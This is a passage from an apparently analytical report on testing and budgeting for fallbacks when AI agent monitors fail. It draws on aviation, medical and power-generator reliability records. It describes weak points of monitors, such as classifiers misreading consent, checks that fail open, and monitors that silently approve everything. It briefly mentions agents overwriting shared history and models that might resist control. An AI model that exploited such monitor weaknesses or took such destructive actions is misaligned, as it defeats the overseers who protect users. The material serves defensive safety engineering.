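None of the Norwegian differences between the first and last columns was significant, but the confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a drop almost as large as the Polish one. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a three-year study of colonoscopy, calls that study's results reassuring too, but Pedersen and colleagues warn that doctors may simply have improved over such a long period.

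Another difference between the two trials is that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether and had time to readjust, while the Polish doctors switched between working with and without it. Someone who relies on a monitor every day and has to manage without it during an outage is more like the Polish doctors. A standby reviewer may be worse off than either group, because all of these doctors kept examining patients themselves.

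### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, describes how the autopilot handed control to the pilots in very difficult conditions. It was night, the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet near storms, and the captain had just left the cockpit to rest. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the two co-pilots had to fly the aircraft themselves.

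The same fault made the aircraft harder to fly by switching the flight controls to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, the loss of lift when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. The pilots therefore had less help from the automation and less reliable instruments just as they took over.

One co-pilot took the controls within seconds, which was fast by the standards of the driving experiments. But he pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. The speed readings were valid again after about a minute. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. Later the warning became misleading, because it stopped when the measured speed was very low and came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

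The co-pilots were qualified, but they had no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed readings there. The autopilot normally flew the plane at that height, so they had little chance to learn on the job either. This is an example of Bainbridge's argument. Other crews had lost their speed readings on the same type of aircraft and kept control, so lack of practice makes failure more likely but not certain.

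An AI monitor can hand over to a human reviewer in the same way. If corrupt logs make it shut down, the reviewer gets the case and the same logs. A handover message should therefore say which information is unreliable. It also helps if the system keeps its simplest protections, such as a ban on deleting backups, when the monitor stops.

### Authority to act

Air France 447 also shows how unclear authority can undo a correction. About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the other co-pilot took over the controls, and the first took them back almost immediately without announcing it. Two reviewers could similarly undo each other's decisions if each can restart an agent that the other has stopped. One named person should be in charge of an incident, and restarting should require that person's agreement.

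Giving someone the authority to overrule an AI isn't enough if using that authority is risky for them. In the Science Media Centre's collection, Allan Tucker of Brunel University says that an expert who overrules an AI may later have to defend the decision, so agreeing can seem safer. Suppose a needless stop costs the company $2,000 and an accident costs $1 million. The company would want a stop whenever the chance of an accident exceeds 0.2%. But a reviewer who must explain every needless stop to an annoyed manager, and is rarely blamed for the AI's mistakes, may wait until an accident looks more likely than not. A company can check for this problem by counting needless stops. If there have been none in a year, its reviewers are probably waiting too long.

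A system can give people less power to approve actions than to refuse them. Claude Code's classifier has a category of actions, such as sending code or secrets outside the organisation, that it should never let through. A user can still refuse these with one click, but to go ahead they must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Administrators can add categories of their own.

### What helps

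There are strong reasons to think that regular practice helps people stay able to take over, but little direct evidence. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator sessions where that isn't practical. After Air France 447, the BEA called for regular training in recovering from stalls, including at high altitude. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled work with the AI switched off and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it, but no trial has shown that such sessions preserve doctors' skills. For people who review AI agents' actions, the choice of cases matters as much as the time spent practising. Almost all of an agent's actions are harmless, so reviewing a random sample mostly gives people practice in approving them. Past cases that the monitor missed would be better material.

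Planted test cases have better experimental support. Airport scanners in many countries project fictitious weapons into images of real bags and notify screeners as soon as they spot one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on 102 students who searched for a T among offset Ls. Each student did two blocks of 250 ordinary searches, a tenth of which contained a T. About half of the students also had 50 extra searches scattered through one block, each containing a T and followed by feedback. These students found more of the ordinary Ts in that block, with hardly any false alarms.

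Later experiments in the series showed why the test cases have to be realistic. When people looked for both Ts and Os, they improved most on whichever letter the researchers planted more often. Planting obvious commands to wipe a disk may therefore do little to help a reviewer notice a subtle leak of customer data. The benefit seemed to come from making targets appear more common rather than from the feedback itself. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every case makes people more reluctant to report a target, probably because it keeps confirming that nothing was there. A company should therefore be wary of telling reviewers after each harmless case that they were right to approve it.

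Planted cases take up reviewers' time. In Becker's experiment, they raised the share of searches with a target from 10% to 25%. If 1% of a reviewer's real cases are dangerous, reaching 25% takes about 32 planted cases for every 100 real ones, which increases the workload by nearly a third. Fewer planted cases may still help, and the software can stop adding them during a surge. Planted cases may also make reviewers too suspicious. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt that tested seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and these also raised false alarms. Planted cases do, however, measure the reviewers' miss rate as they work. Anthropic's study showed a safe way to run them, since it changed only the text of the prompt and no dangerous command could run.

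The evidence on context comes mostly from AI monitors. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it took "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user can judge better than any monitor whether they agreed, provided the prompt is explicit, such as "This will permanently overwrite the shared history. Did you want that?" If the prompt shows only the command and an "approve" button, the user has to work out what the danger is and what they are being asked to confirm.

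The classifier got worse at catching actions that went too far when Anthropic let it read the agent's explanations and tool outputs. Anthropic suspects that the shorter record was easier to read and left less room for the agent's framing. People may well react similarly, so an escalation should probably start with the exact action, what it would permanently change and what the user originally asked for, with the agent's reasons further down.

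The reason for the escalation belongs there too, because a user who sees only that prompts have returned can't tell a long session from a dangerous one. Claude Code's prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and these can mean quite different things. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's tests. At that rate, twenty false blocks would build up over about 5,000 harmless actions, but three in a row would almost never happen by chance. Three in a row suggest that the agent is trying to do something dangerous or that the classifier keeps misjudging the same task.

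## Testing the fallback under the conditions that trigger it

Planted cases show whether a reviewer still spots danger, but other parts of a fallback can also break unnoticed. The script that stops the agent may use an expired password, or the backup monitor may no longer receive the agent's file changes. These faults cause no trouble until the fallback is needed, so the only way to find them sooner is to test it.

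### How often to test, and what a test can find

Suppose hidden faults arise at a rate of λ a year, and engineers test the fallback every τ years and repair what they find. A fault is equally likely to arise at any time between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval. As long as faults are rare, the average probability of failure on demand is about

λτ / 2

With 0.1 faults a year, yearly tests give 5% and monthly tests give 0.4%.

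The formula assumes a perfect test. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, a perfect test reveals every hidden fault, introduces no new ones and takes place in the same conditions as a real demand. Real tests fall short of this. If a test can reveal only a share c of the faults, and the others stay hidden for T years until a complete overhaul, the average becomes

c × λτ/2 + (1 − c) × λT/2

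The table uses 0.1 faults a year and an overhaul every five years.

| Test interval | Test can reveal 70% of faults | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 11.0% | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| Monthly | 7.8% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| Weekly | 7.6% | 2.6% | 0.1% |

A yearly test that can reveal 90% of faults is better than a weekly one that can reveal 70%. Once tests are monthly, almost all the remaining risk comes from faults that the test can't reveal, and running the same test more often won't find them.

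The 70% figure is realistic for some equipment. Valve Magazine (2017) gives it as typical for a test that confirms only that a safety valve can fully open and close. The figure may be much lower if the valve has to shut tightly, since a valve can move freely and still leak.

A company can estimate c for its own fallback by listing the possible faults and, for each one, guessing how common it is and working out how likely a given test is to reveal it. Suppose the fallback is a team of human reviewers. In an alert test, the software sends an alert and a reviewer presses a button to confirm that it arrived. In an outage drill, engineers cut off the monitor for a group of agents on a busy day, and the reviewers have to handle the cases.

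| Hidden fault | Share of faults | Chance the alert test reveals it | Chance the drill reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts don't reach a reviewer | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Reviewers can't log in to stop the agent | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| The queue crashes under heavy load | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Instructions don't cover a new kind of case | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| Weighted average (c) | | 40% | 86% |

With the same 0.1 faults a year and five-year overhaul, the chance of failure on demand is 15% with a monthly alert test alone, about 8% with a yearly drill alone, and 6% with both. The percentages in the table are invented, but writing them down shows which faults no test would find.

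Tests also have a cost if the fallback can't work during one. According to Ma (2023), in *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, emergency generators at US nuclear plants are out of service for tests, maintenance or repairs about 1.5% of the time, while they fail to start on only about 0.2% of demands. If each test takes the fallback out of service for a time d, it adds d/τ to the average, and the best interval is

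τ = √(2d/λ)

For a two-hour test and 0.1 faults a year, that is about 25 days. If the fallback can keep working during its tests, this limit no longer applies.

### Faults that hide in AI monitors

Confirming that a monitor is running misses some of the most serious faults. After an update, the monitor may run as before even though the evidence it needs has moved to another field, lost its labels or started to arrive only after the monitor has made its check. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (2026), which looks at software frameworks for building applications on language models, tests for this by placing a known test item only where the evidence has moved to. It then records whether the monitor detects the item and what the system does next.

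An operator can do the same with a harmless marker that the fallback should always flag. The best time to run this test is after every update to the agent, the monitor or the software between them, because updates cause this kind of fault. A monthly test could leave a fault in place for four weeks.

Other faults appear only when a check breaks. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) describes an optional safety check in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, in which a model decides whether an action complies with a policy. The check can end in six ways, and five of them, including a failed request, let the action through. Two later safeguards would block the action if the check reported an error, but the program has already turned the error into an ordinary approval. A team could test the check on thousands of actions with the model working normally and never discover this fault.

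### The record of emergency generators

A test can also be too easy. US nuclear plants have the best data on how much this matters, because over 95% of the demands on their emergency generators are tests. Ma, of Idaho National Laboratory, identified the real demands from 2003 to 2022, when a circuit at a plant had lost power and the generator had to supply it. He then compared the number of failures with the number predicted from industry-wide failure rates.

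| Task | Real demands | Failures | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 597 starts | 0 | 1.3 |
| Take up the load and run for an hour | 347 loadings | 1 | 1.1 |
| Keep running after that | 5,346 hours | 4 | 6.3 |

The generators did at least as well as predicted. The predictions are based on both tests and real demands, but tests make up so much of the data that including the real demands hardly affects the comparison.

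With so few failures, the separate rates are very uncertain. There were no failures in 597 starts, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.5% at 95% confidence, more than twice the industry estimate. The rate for loading could be about four times its estimate. All three rows together are more informative, since five failures against 8.7 expected would be unlikely if real demands produced even 1.3 times as many failures as predicted. However, running hours account for most of that total. The record is good evidence against a large overall difference between tests and real demands, but it can't rule out a doubling of the failure rate at start-up.

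It also covers only part of the backup system. Ma's definition of a generator leaves out the ventilation of its room and the device that connects equipment to it in sequence, so a generator could have a perfect record in a plant whose backup power failed.

The separate rates don't show how often generators fail together, either. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, explains that plants test their generators one at a time so that backup power stays available, but a loss of outside power can require all of them at once. The data contained only six shared failures. The estimated chance that both generators in a pair fail to start ranges from 1.3 to 3.2 in 100,000, depending on what an analyst assumes about how plants ran the tests, so even an industry with decades of records can't determine this figure to within a factor of two.

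An average can also hide bad equipment. Seven generators from two manufacturers failed about three times as often as the industry-wide rates predicted. A company buying a backup monitor should ask for results from its own set-up, since a good average over the vendor's customers may not apply to it.

### Hospitals in ordinary outages and in a hurricane

Hospital generators have a worse record, especially in a disaster. *Survey shows EES systems highly reliable* (Flannery, 2014) reports on surveys by ASHE, a US association of hospital engineers. The backup system failed to start properly in five of 370 power cuts (1.35%) between July 2011 and June 2014, and failed to start in ten of 172 power cuts (5.8%) during Hurricane Sandy in October 2012. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

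In the Sandy survey, more healthcare facilities had trouble with backup power after it started than during the switch to it. Of the 138 facilities that lost power, 13 said critical equipment didn't switch to backup within the required ten seconds, and another 24 had a problem with the backup later, before normal power returned. In total, 37 of the 138 (27%) had some kind of failure. Most of the 24 later problems lasted less than an hour, but four lasted longer than 96 hours.

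None of the 138 facilities had to evacuate because it lost power, which Flannery credits to careful emergency planning. But ProPublica's *Why Do Hospital Generators Keep Failing?* (2012) reports that NYU Langone Medical Center in New York evacuated all 215 of its patients during the storm after both of its backup systems failed. Palisades Medical Center in New Jersey also evacuated after two generators failed, so the Sandy survey must have missed at least some of the worst cases. The survey of ordinary outages had a response rate of only 16.5%, and Flannery gives no rate for the Sandy survey. Hospitals whose generators had failed badly may have been less willing to answer, in which case the true failure rates are higher.

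| | Nuclear plants | Hospitals, ordinary outages | Hospitals, Sandy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed starts | 0 of 597 | 5 of 370 | 10 of 172 |
| What counts as a failure | The generator fails | The backup system fails | The backup system fails |
| Source | Industry database | Voluntary survey | Voluntary survey |

The nuclear and hospital records differ partly because they count different things. The hospital surveys include the automatic switch that moves the building from the grid to the generators, and that switch caused five of the nine failures in ordinary outages, including both complete failures. Most of the nine affected only part of the backup system. The hospitals also counted power cuts rather than generators, and one power cut may require several generators, so the 1.35% is not a failure rate for a single generator.

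The difference between the two hospital figures probably has more to do with the conditions. In an ordinary power cut, the generator has to do roughly what it does in a test. Sandy also brought floodwater, which could disable backup equipment directly, as at Fukushima, and some outages lasted a week. At the time, the main US hospital accreditor required a 30-minute test 12 times a year and a four-hour test every three years, so a week-long outage was 42 times as long as the longer test. Of the 24 later problems during Sandy, 13 were in fuel or cooling systems, where trouble can take hours to develop.

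A spokeswoman for NYU Langone said its generators complied with all regulations and that the hospital tested them "all the time", which may well be true. An official report on the 2003 New York blackout had already found that some hospital generators malfunctioned despite passing the required tests, with problems such as faulty switches and overheating.

A reader commenting on the ProPublica article described a generator that had passed its tests for seven years. During a real power cut after a tornado, it ran low on fuel within about five hours because the pump that refilled its tank wasn't connected to emergency power. The tests had missed this because the pump refilled the tank after grid power came back. Nobody has confirmed the story, but the mistake is easy to make.

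The two records suggest that test results are more likely to carry over to an AI fallback when the real demand resembles the test. If one monitor process crashes and a backup takes over, the demand is much like a test, so a good test record is reassuring. If the cloud provider fails or thousands of agents behave strangely at once, conditions are closer to those during Sandy, and good results in easy tests may mean little. Anyone who relies on the test record should ask for separate results for the two kinds of demand.

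### How many trials a claim needs

Testers often claim too much from a few successes. If n independent trials produce no failures, the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of research on robots and similar machines, puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. To support a claim that a fallback fails no more than 1% of the times it is needed, a company needs about 300 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the number of trials required considerably.

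| Claimed maximum failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

These numbers are for 95% confidence. The earlier figure of about 90 demands for a 5% limit was for 99%.

Monthly drills would take 25 years to produce 300 trials, and a short run of successes is weak evidence. Suppose a hospital's backup fails on 5.8% of demands, the rate for failed starts during Sandy, and the monthly tests are as hard as the storm. The backup would still have about a 50% chance of passing all 12 tests in a year.

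The tester should set the limit on the failure rate before the trials begin. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, requires this and classes a claim as unresolved if the result is consistent with a failure rate above the limit. Under that rule, the claim that a fallback fails at most 1% of the time is still unresolved after 50 trials without a failure.

Testers also shouldn't stop whenever the results look good, because the formula assumes a number of trials fixed in advance. A fallback that fails on 2% of demands has only about one chance in 400 of passing 299 trials in a row, but a team that dismisses each failure as bad luck and restarts the count will eventually get a clean run. A new count is fair if the team has repaired a fault, but it should use new cases. *Physical AI* also describes a sequential test designed for early stopping, which cut the number of trials by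 up to 32%.

The trials have to be independent too. A tester could write 300 dangerous commands by taking 30 and changing the file names. If the ten versions of each command always pass or fail together, there are only 30 independent trials, and a clean run supports an upper limit of 9.5% on the failure rate rather than 1%.

These numbers become impractical for very rare harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) concludes that safety evaluations for rare categories of harm fall short of the precision they need by three orders of magnitude. Testing the fallback separately saves work only if the company has already collected dangerous commands that the primary missed. If the primary misses 1% of dangerous commands and the fallback misses at most 5% of those, at most 0.05% get past both. Showing the 0.05% directly takes about 6,000 dangerous commands without a failure.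 Showing the 5% takes only 59 commands that the primary missed, all caught by the fallback, but collecting those 59 from scratch takes about 5,900 dangerous commands. It is therefore worth keeping every miss that turns up in normal operation.

Choosing between two fallbacks takes fewer cases than proving that either is good. When both are tested on the same cases, only the cases that one catches and the other misses help show which is better. Suppose that on 59 commands that the main defence missed, backup A catches 12 that backup B lets through, and B catches three that A lets through. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 3.5% of the time, so A is probably better, though both may still be poor.

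### A test plan for an AI fallback

Switching off the primary in production tests more of the system than any other exercise, because it uses the real trigger, reviewers and permissions. It also removes a protection, so the team should start with a few agents doing reversible work and agree beforehand when to stop. The team can limit the risk by keeping the monitor running in the background. The system behaves as though the monitor had failed and sends its cases to the fallback, but the monitor can still block a dangerous action that the fallback approves. This also gives the team both verdicts on each case.

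Cutting off the monitor completely is only one way for it to fail, and probably the easiest to detect.

| Simulated failure of the primary | What should happen |
|---|---|
| It doesn't answer | The trigger fires after the time limit |
| It answers after the time limit | The late answer doesn't overturn a decision already made |
| Its answer is empty or unreadable | The system treats this as a failure, not as approval |
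| It fails on every other request | Cases don't bounce back and forth between the two layers |
| It approves everything | A planted case or a separate rule reveals the problem |

The last failure matters most because a timer can't detect it. If a monitor normally blocks 1% of actions and has blocked none of the last 1,000, something is almost certainly wrong, so a count of blocked actions can serve as an extra trigger, which needs testing like any other.

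Live drills produce few dangerous cases, so the team also needs to replay past cases that the primary missed. It shows the fallback a stored transcript up to the dangerous action and records the verdict, without running any command. This measures the conditional failure rate directly. The known misses are probably easier to catch than the unknown ones, because somebody eventually noticed them, so the measured rate is likely to be too low. Engineers should also keep some misses out of the set they use for tuning. If they adjust the backup monitor until it catches all 59, that result won't show how well it catches misses it wasn't tuned on.

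The team should keep some whole categories of cases out of the tuning. Bhatti and Vaddina's safety routers did well on familiar kinds of request and much worse on new ones, and a backup monitor could do the same. The team might tune the monitor without any database cases, test it on those, and then repeat this for e-mail, payments and cloud settings. To make a claim about each of these four categories with a 5% limit, it needs at least 236 cases, 59 in each. The average over all four could still hide a category in which the fallback fails badly.

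The next step is to combine faults with heavy load, which is hard to do realistically. Gabrielson of AWS gives the example of a program that requests memory and, if that fails, tries to get it another way. A tester can easily fake the failed request, but in real life the request fails because the machine is running out of memory, which also affects everything else on it, including the fallback.

A test should therefore reproduce the cause of the failure, not just the symptom. Engineers can increase the traffic to a copy of the system until the monitor fails, rather than switching it off, and then check whether the alerts, the queue and the backup monitor still work. They might find that the agents' repeated requests have also used up the backup's quota.

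There are too many combinations of faults to test them all. Ten possible faults make 45 pairs, and testing each pair 59 times would take 2,655 trials. It makes sense to start with pairs that a single event would cause, such as a failed monitor and a slow chat tool hosted by the same cloud provider. Pairs with unrelated causes, such as a failed monitor and a billing error, can be tested later.

### Running the fallback all the time

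AWS prefers not to rely on rare tests. If a fallback is essential, Gabrielson advises running it continuously in production alongside the primary and treating its answers as equally valid. A service could, for example, get an answer from each and choose between them at random. He points out that this turns the fallback into failover, because the second mechanism no longer runs only after a failure.

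A company could let its backup monitor decide on a random 5% of actions, while the primary monitor also checks them and can still block anything dangerous. This would cost roughly 5% as much as running the backup full time. The company would then notice a crash, an expired login or a missing data feed within minutes instead of at the next monthly test. It would also get a steady supply of cases where the two monitors disagree.

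Constant use does not reveal every fault. In the earlier example, where a test can reveal 70% of faults, shrinking the interval to an hour brings the term for those faults close to zero, but the 7.5% from the remaining faults stays. Ordinary use doesn't show how the backup copes with 20 times the traffic or with the commands that the primary misses. Constant use can replace the monthly check, but not the drills and replays.

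Anthropic gets some of this benefit automatically because Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 also serve customers directly, so the company would quickly notice if either stopped working. The switch from Fable 5 to Opus still needs its own tests because it can fail even when both models are working, such as in an app's retry button.

Safe modes and human reviewers are harder to run constantly. A company can't stop all its agents every hour to check that the stop button works. Operators of chemical and oil plants have the same problem with shutdown valves, because closing one fully can halt production, and restarting a plant carries its own risks. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a partial test, in which the valve moves only 15% or 20% of the way. This shows that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it will close tightly. Similarly, a company could pause one AI agent in a hundred for a minute, or roll back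 one small batch of changes on a copy of the database. Such a test can run daily, with a stop of the whole fleet once or twice a year.

Someone with no stake in the result should run the full drill. *R-BED* ranks evidence by the tester's independence, from the team that builds or runs the system up to an outside party with no commercial interest in the outcome. An outside tester may be too expensive for a monthly check. For the yearly drill, even a colleague from another department is likely to choose conditions less favourable to the fallback than the engineers who built it would.

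### Fault injection for AI agents

Researchers have begun to publish tools for this kind of test. Fault injection means causing faults on purpose to see how a system responds. Chaos engineering, which began at Netflix, does this to systems in live use. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic use of chaos engineering to evaluate agents built on language models. It simulates faults that occur in production, such as timeouts and limits on the number of requests.

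Other work tries to make the faults more realistic. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) concerns the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to outside tools. Its fault injector sits between the agent and the tools, so testers don't have to change the agent. It produces wrong content, delays and badly formatted answers, in proportions based on incidents in 1,774 software projects. Faults can be permanent, one-off or intermittent. The paper's subtitle is "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", so a company shouldn't assume that a larger model will handle a broken tool better.

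The variety of faults matters because many fallback triggers are built for permanent ones. A monitor that is down for an hour will exceed any time limit. But if a monitor drops a tenth of its requests, a trigger that needs three consecutive failures would hardly ever fire, even though 10% of actions go unchecked.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that can delay a model's reply or replace it with a timeout, a network error or a notice that the user has sent too many requests. Testers can rerun the same task under different faults, and the tool labels every injected fault in the log. Engineers need these labels during live tests to tell drills from real failures. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) studies faults in the messages between agents by comparing matched runs. This helps reveal silent failures, where a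 fault spoils the result without causing an error message.

These tools mostly test whether agents can do their work when something breaks. Finishing a task after the monitor fails counts as a success for fault tolerance, but it is a safety failure if the agent should have stopped and waited for a reviewer. A company can still use the tools to cause faults when testing a safety fallback, as long as it counts the dangerous actions that got through instead of completed tasks.

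Of the tests by AI developers described so far, Anthropic's comparison of its classifier with human testers comes closest to what a buyer needs. But the testers were approving prompts in ordinary sessions, not stepping in after the classifier had failed, so the comparison didn't test an outage. AI companies may run outage drills without publishing the results, so a buyer should ask how many trials they ran, under what conditions, and how many failures there were.

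### What the EU AI Act asks of backups

European law will soon require high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. The article names redundancy as one possible way to make a system robust, and redundancy may include "backup or fail-safe plans", so backups are optional. Article 15 sets no maximum failure rate for backups and doesn't require testing them under stress. Article 9, on risk management, also covers testing, but only in general terms.

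*Recital 75*, an explanatory passage in the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives mechanisms for safely interrupting a system's operation as an example of a robustness measure. A stop button would fit that description even if nobody had ever tested it under heavy load.

The rules don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October, the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the others, so a later standard could add the stress tests that Article 15 leaves out.

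AESIA, the Spanish AI regulator, tells developers in an early guide to robustness under the Act to deliberately disturb the model's inputs when they validate it. The guide's section on backup plans recommends copies in different locations, capacity that grows with demand, and tests that restore data, but it doesn't mention testing the backup during a fault or an overload. A developer could follow that section and still not know whether the backup works when the primary is down.

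The rule for US hospitals at the time of Sandy was more specific and set how often they had to test-run their generators and for how long, but NYU Langone still lost power. A company that builds a fallback should treat the legal requirement as a minimum and test the fallback under the worst conditions in which it expects to need it. Many coding agents probably fall outside the Act's high-risk categories, so for them the customer's contract may be the only document that requires such a test.

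## Budgeting for a fallback that performs worse than in tests

Drills and replays may show that a fallback misses one dangerous action in ten on a quiet day and more than half during an outage. The company then has to work out how much harm to expect in a year and which improvement is worth paying for. A single average miss rate isn't enough for this, because dangerous actions, misses by the main defence and misses by the fallback all tend to increase on the same days.

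### A calculation for normal and stress conditions

Whoever writes a control protocol can work out the expected number of harmful actions separately for normal and stress conditions, then add the two. For each condition, the number is

days a year × harmful attempts a day × primary's miss rate × fallback's miss rate

A harmful attempt is any dangerous action that an agent tries to take, whether by mistake or because an attacker has tricked it. The fallback's miss rate is its rate on cases that the primary missed, including those that never reach the fallback because the trigger didn't fire. Here is an example with made-up numbers:

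| | Normal conditions | Stress conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Days a year | 364 | 1 |
| Harmful attempts a day | 10 | 100 |
| Primary's miss rate | 2% | 50% |
| Fallback's miss rate | 10% | 60% |
| Harmful actions a year | 7.3 | 30 |

The total is 37.3 harmful actions a year, and 80% of them happen on a single day. If the company had tested the fallback only in normal conditions and used the 10% figure throughout, it would have expected 12.3, a third of the true figure.

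Using averages for the whole year doesn't solve the problem. Over all 3,740 attempts, the primary misses 3.3%, and a fallback tested on a representative sample of those attempts would miss 11.3%. Multiplying the number of attempts by both rates gives 13.9 harmful actions. Both averages are correct, but multiplying them doesn't account for the two layers doing badly on the same day.

The total is also a long-run average, and individual years can differ widely from it. If stress days come at random, once a year on average, 37% of years will have none and 26% will have two or more. A year with none has about seven harmful actions, and a year with two has about 67. After a few years without a stress day, a company could easily mistake seven for its usual figure. Even if stress days came only once every four years on average, they would add about as much harm over time as all the normal days.

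### What each improvement saves

| Improvement | Harmful actions avoided a year | Harmful actions left |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the fallback's miss rate on normal days | 3.6 | 33.6 |
| Halve the fallback's miss rate under stress | 15 | 22.3 |
| Pause the system for 90% of the stress day | 27 | 10.3 |
| Pause, and halve the miss rate under stress | 28.5 | 8.8 |
| Pause, and halve the miss rate on normal days | 30.6 | 6.6 |

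Pausing the system saves the most, and it doesn't require a better fallback. Once the company can do this, most of the remaining harm happens on normal days, so improving the fallback's performance on those days saves more than improving its performance under stress.

The figure of 27 depends on the attempts being spread evenly over the day and not resuming after the pause. For the pause to cover 90% of the day, the system must stop within about the first two and a half hours. If half of the attempts come before then, the pause prevents only 15 harmful actions. If an attacker waits for the system to restart, the pause may prevent none.

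A pause costs money too. Suppose a harmful action costs $10,000 on average and a day of service is worth $50,000. The pause prevents $270,000 of harm and loses $45,000 of service, a net benefit of $225,000. A false alarm that stops the system for two hours costs about $4,200, so 54 false alarms a year would cancel that benefit. If a harmful action cost only $1,000, the pause would prevent $27,000 of harm, less than the $45,000 of lost service. Stopping only the irreversible actions might then be a better choice.

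A stricter fallback also blocks more harmless actions. Suppose a stricter setting halves the fallback's miss rate but wrongly blocks 20 more actions on a normal day and 200 more on the stress day, at a cost of $5 each. Over a year's normal days, the stricter setting costs $36,400 and prevents 3.6 harmful actions, or about $10,000 for each one prevented. On the stress day, it costs $1,000 and prevents 15, or about $67 each. It may make sense to use the stricter setting only when calls to the fallback rise sharply.

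### Which guesses matter most

Nobody knows these inputs exactly, so the next step is to vary them one at a time and see how the total changes.

| Input | Range | Harmful actions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stress days a year | 0.2 to 3 | 13 to 97 |
| Harmful attempts on a stress day | 30 to 300 | 16 to 97 |
| Primary's miss rate under stress | 20% to 90% | 19 to 61 |
| Fallback's miss rate under stress | 26% to 88% | 20 to 51 |
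| Fallback's miss rate on normal days | 5% to 20% | 34 to 45 |

If a fallback misses six out of ten cases in a drill, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is 26% to 88%. The fallback's miss rate on normal days is the easiest of these inputs to measure but affects the total least.

The total is very uncertain, but it is clearer which improvement to choose. If any one input changes within these ranges, pausing still prevents more harmful actions than halving the fallback's miss rate on normal days. Halving the miss rate prevents more only if several of the stress figures are low at once. A company can therefore decide to build a pause before it knows whether to expect 20 harmful actions a year or 90.

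The number of attempts may be the hardest input to estimate. A company can count attacks from outside, but it can't easily predict how often a new model will do something dangerous on its own. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers haven't yet agreed on how to measure the risk that more capable models will resist human control or try to take control themselves. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. The company should therefore repeat the calculation for each new model, even if the monitor and the fallback stay the same.

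### How much credit a backup can earn

Chemical engineers have a standard method, layer of protection analysis (LOPA), to stop people from relying too much on a backup. The analyst estimates how often something will start to go wrong, multiplies that by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand, and compares the result with a target. According to slides from the UK's Health and Safety Laboratory (HSL, 2016), the method's rules guard against dependent failures. The analyst leaves any safeguard that fails the rules out of the calculation.

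*Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA* (Beedle, 2020) analyses a tank that could overfill, burst and start a fire. A faulty level control or an operator's mistake could cause the overfill.

| | Level control fails | Operator makes a mistake at start-up |
|---|---|---|
| How often | 0.1 a year | 0.2 a year |
| High-level alarm fails | No credit | 0.1 |
| Automatic pressure control fails | No credit | 0.1 |
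| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Someone is close enough to be killed | 0.1 | 1 |
| Fatal accidents a year | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |

The alarm and the pressure control belong to the same computer system as the level control, so they get no credit when the level control fails, though they do when the cause is an operator's mistake. The consultancy Primatech notes that a safeguard may count as independent in one scenario and not in another, and that people often get this wrong.

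The total is 0.00012 fatal accidents a year, and the target is 0.000001. To meet it, the plant needs another safeguard that fails on no more than 0.83% of demands. If the pressure control got credit in both columns, a safeguard that failed on 3.3% would be enough. The decision about independence means the added safeguard can fail only a quarter as often.

A safeguard has to pass several tests to earn credit. GE's *LOPA Workflow*, a software manual, lists independence, specificity, dependability and auditability, which it attributes to the industry standard IEC 61511. An AI company could apply them as follows:

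| Test | What the fallback has to show | A fallback that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | It still works after whatever stopped the primary | A backup monitor on the same servers |
| Specificity | It prevents the harm in question | A detector of data leaks, if the danger is deleted backups |
| Dependability | It has a known failure rate | A reviewer whom nobody has tested |
| Auditability | Someone else can check the evidence | A stop button with no record of drills |

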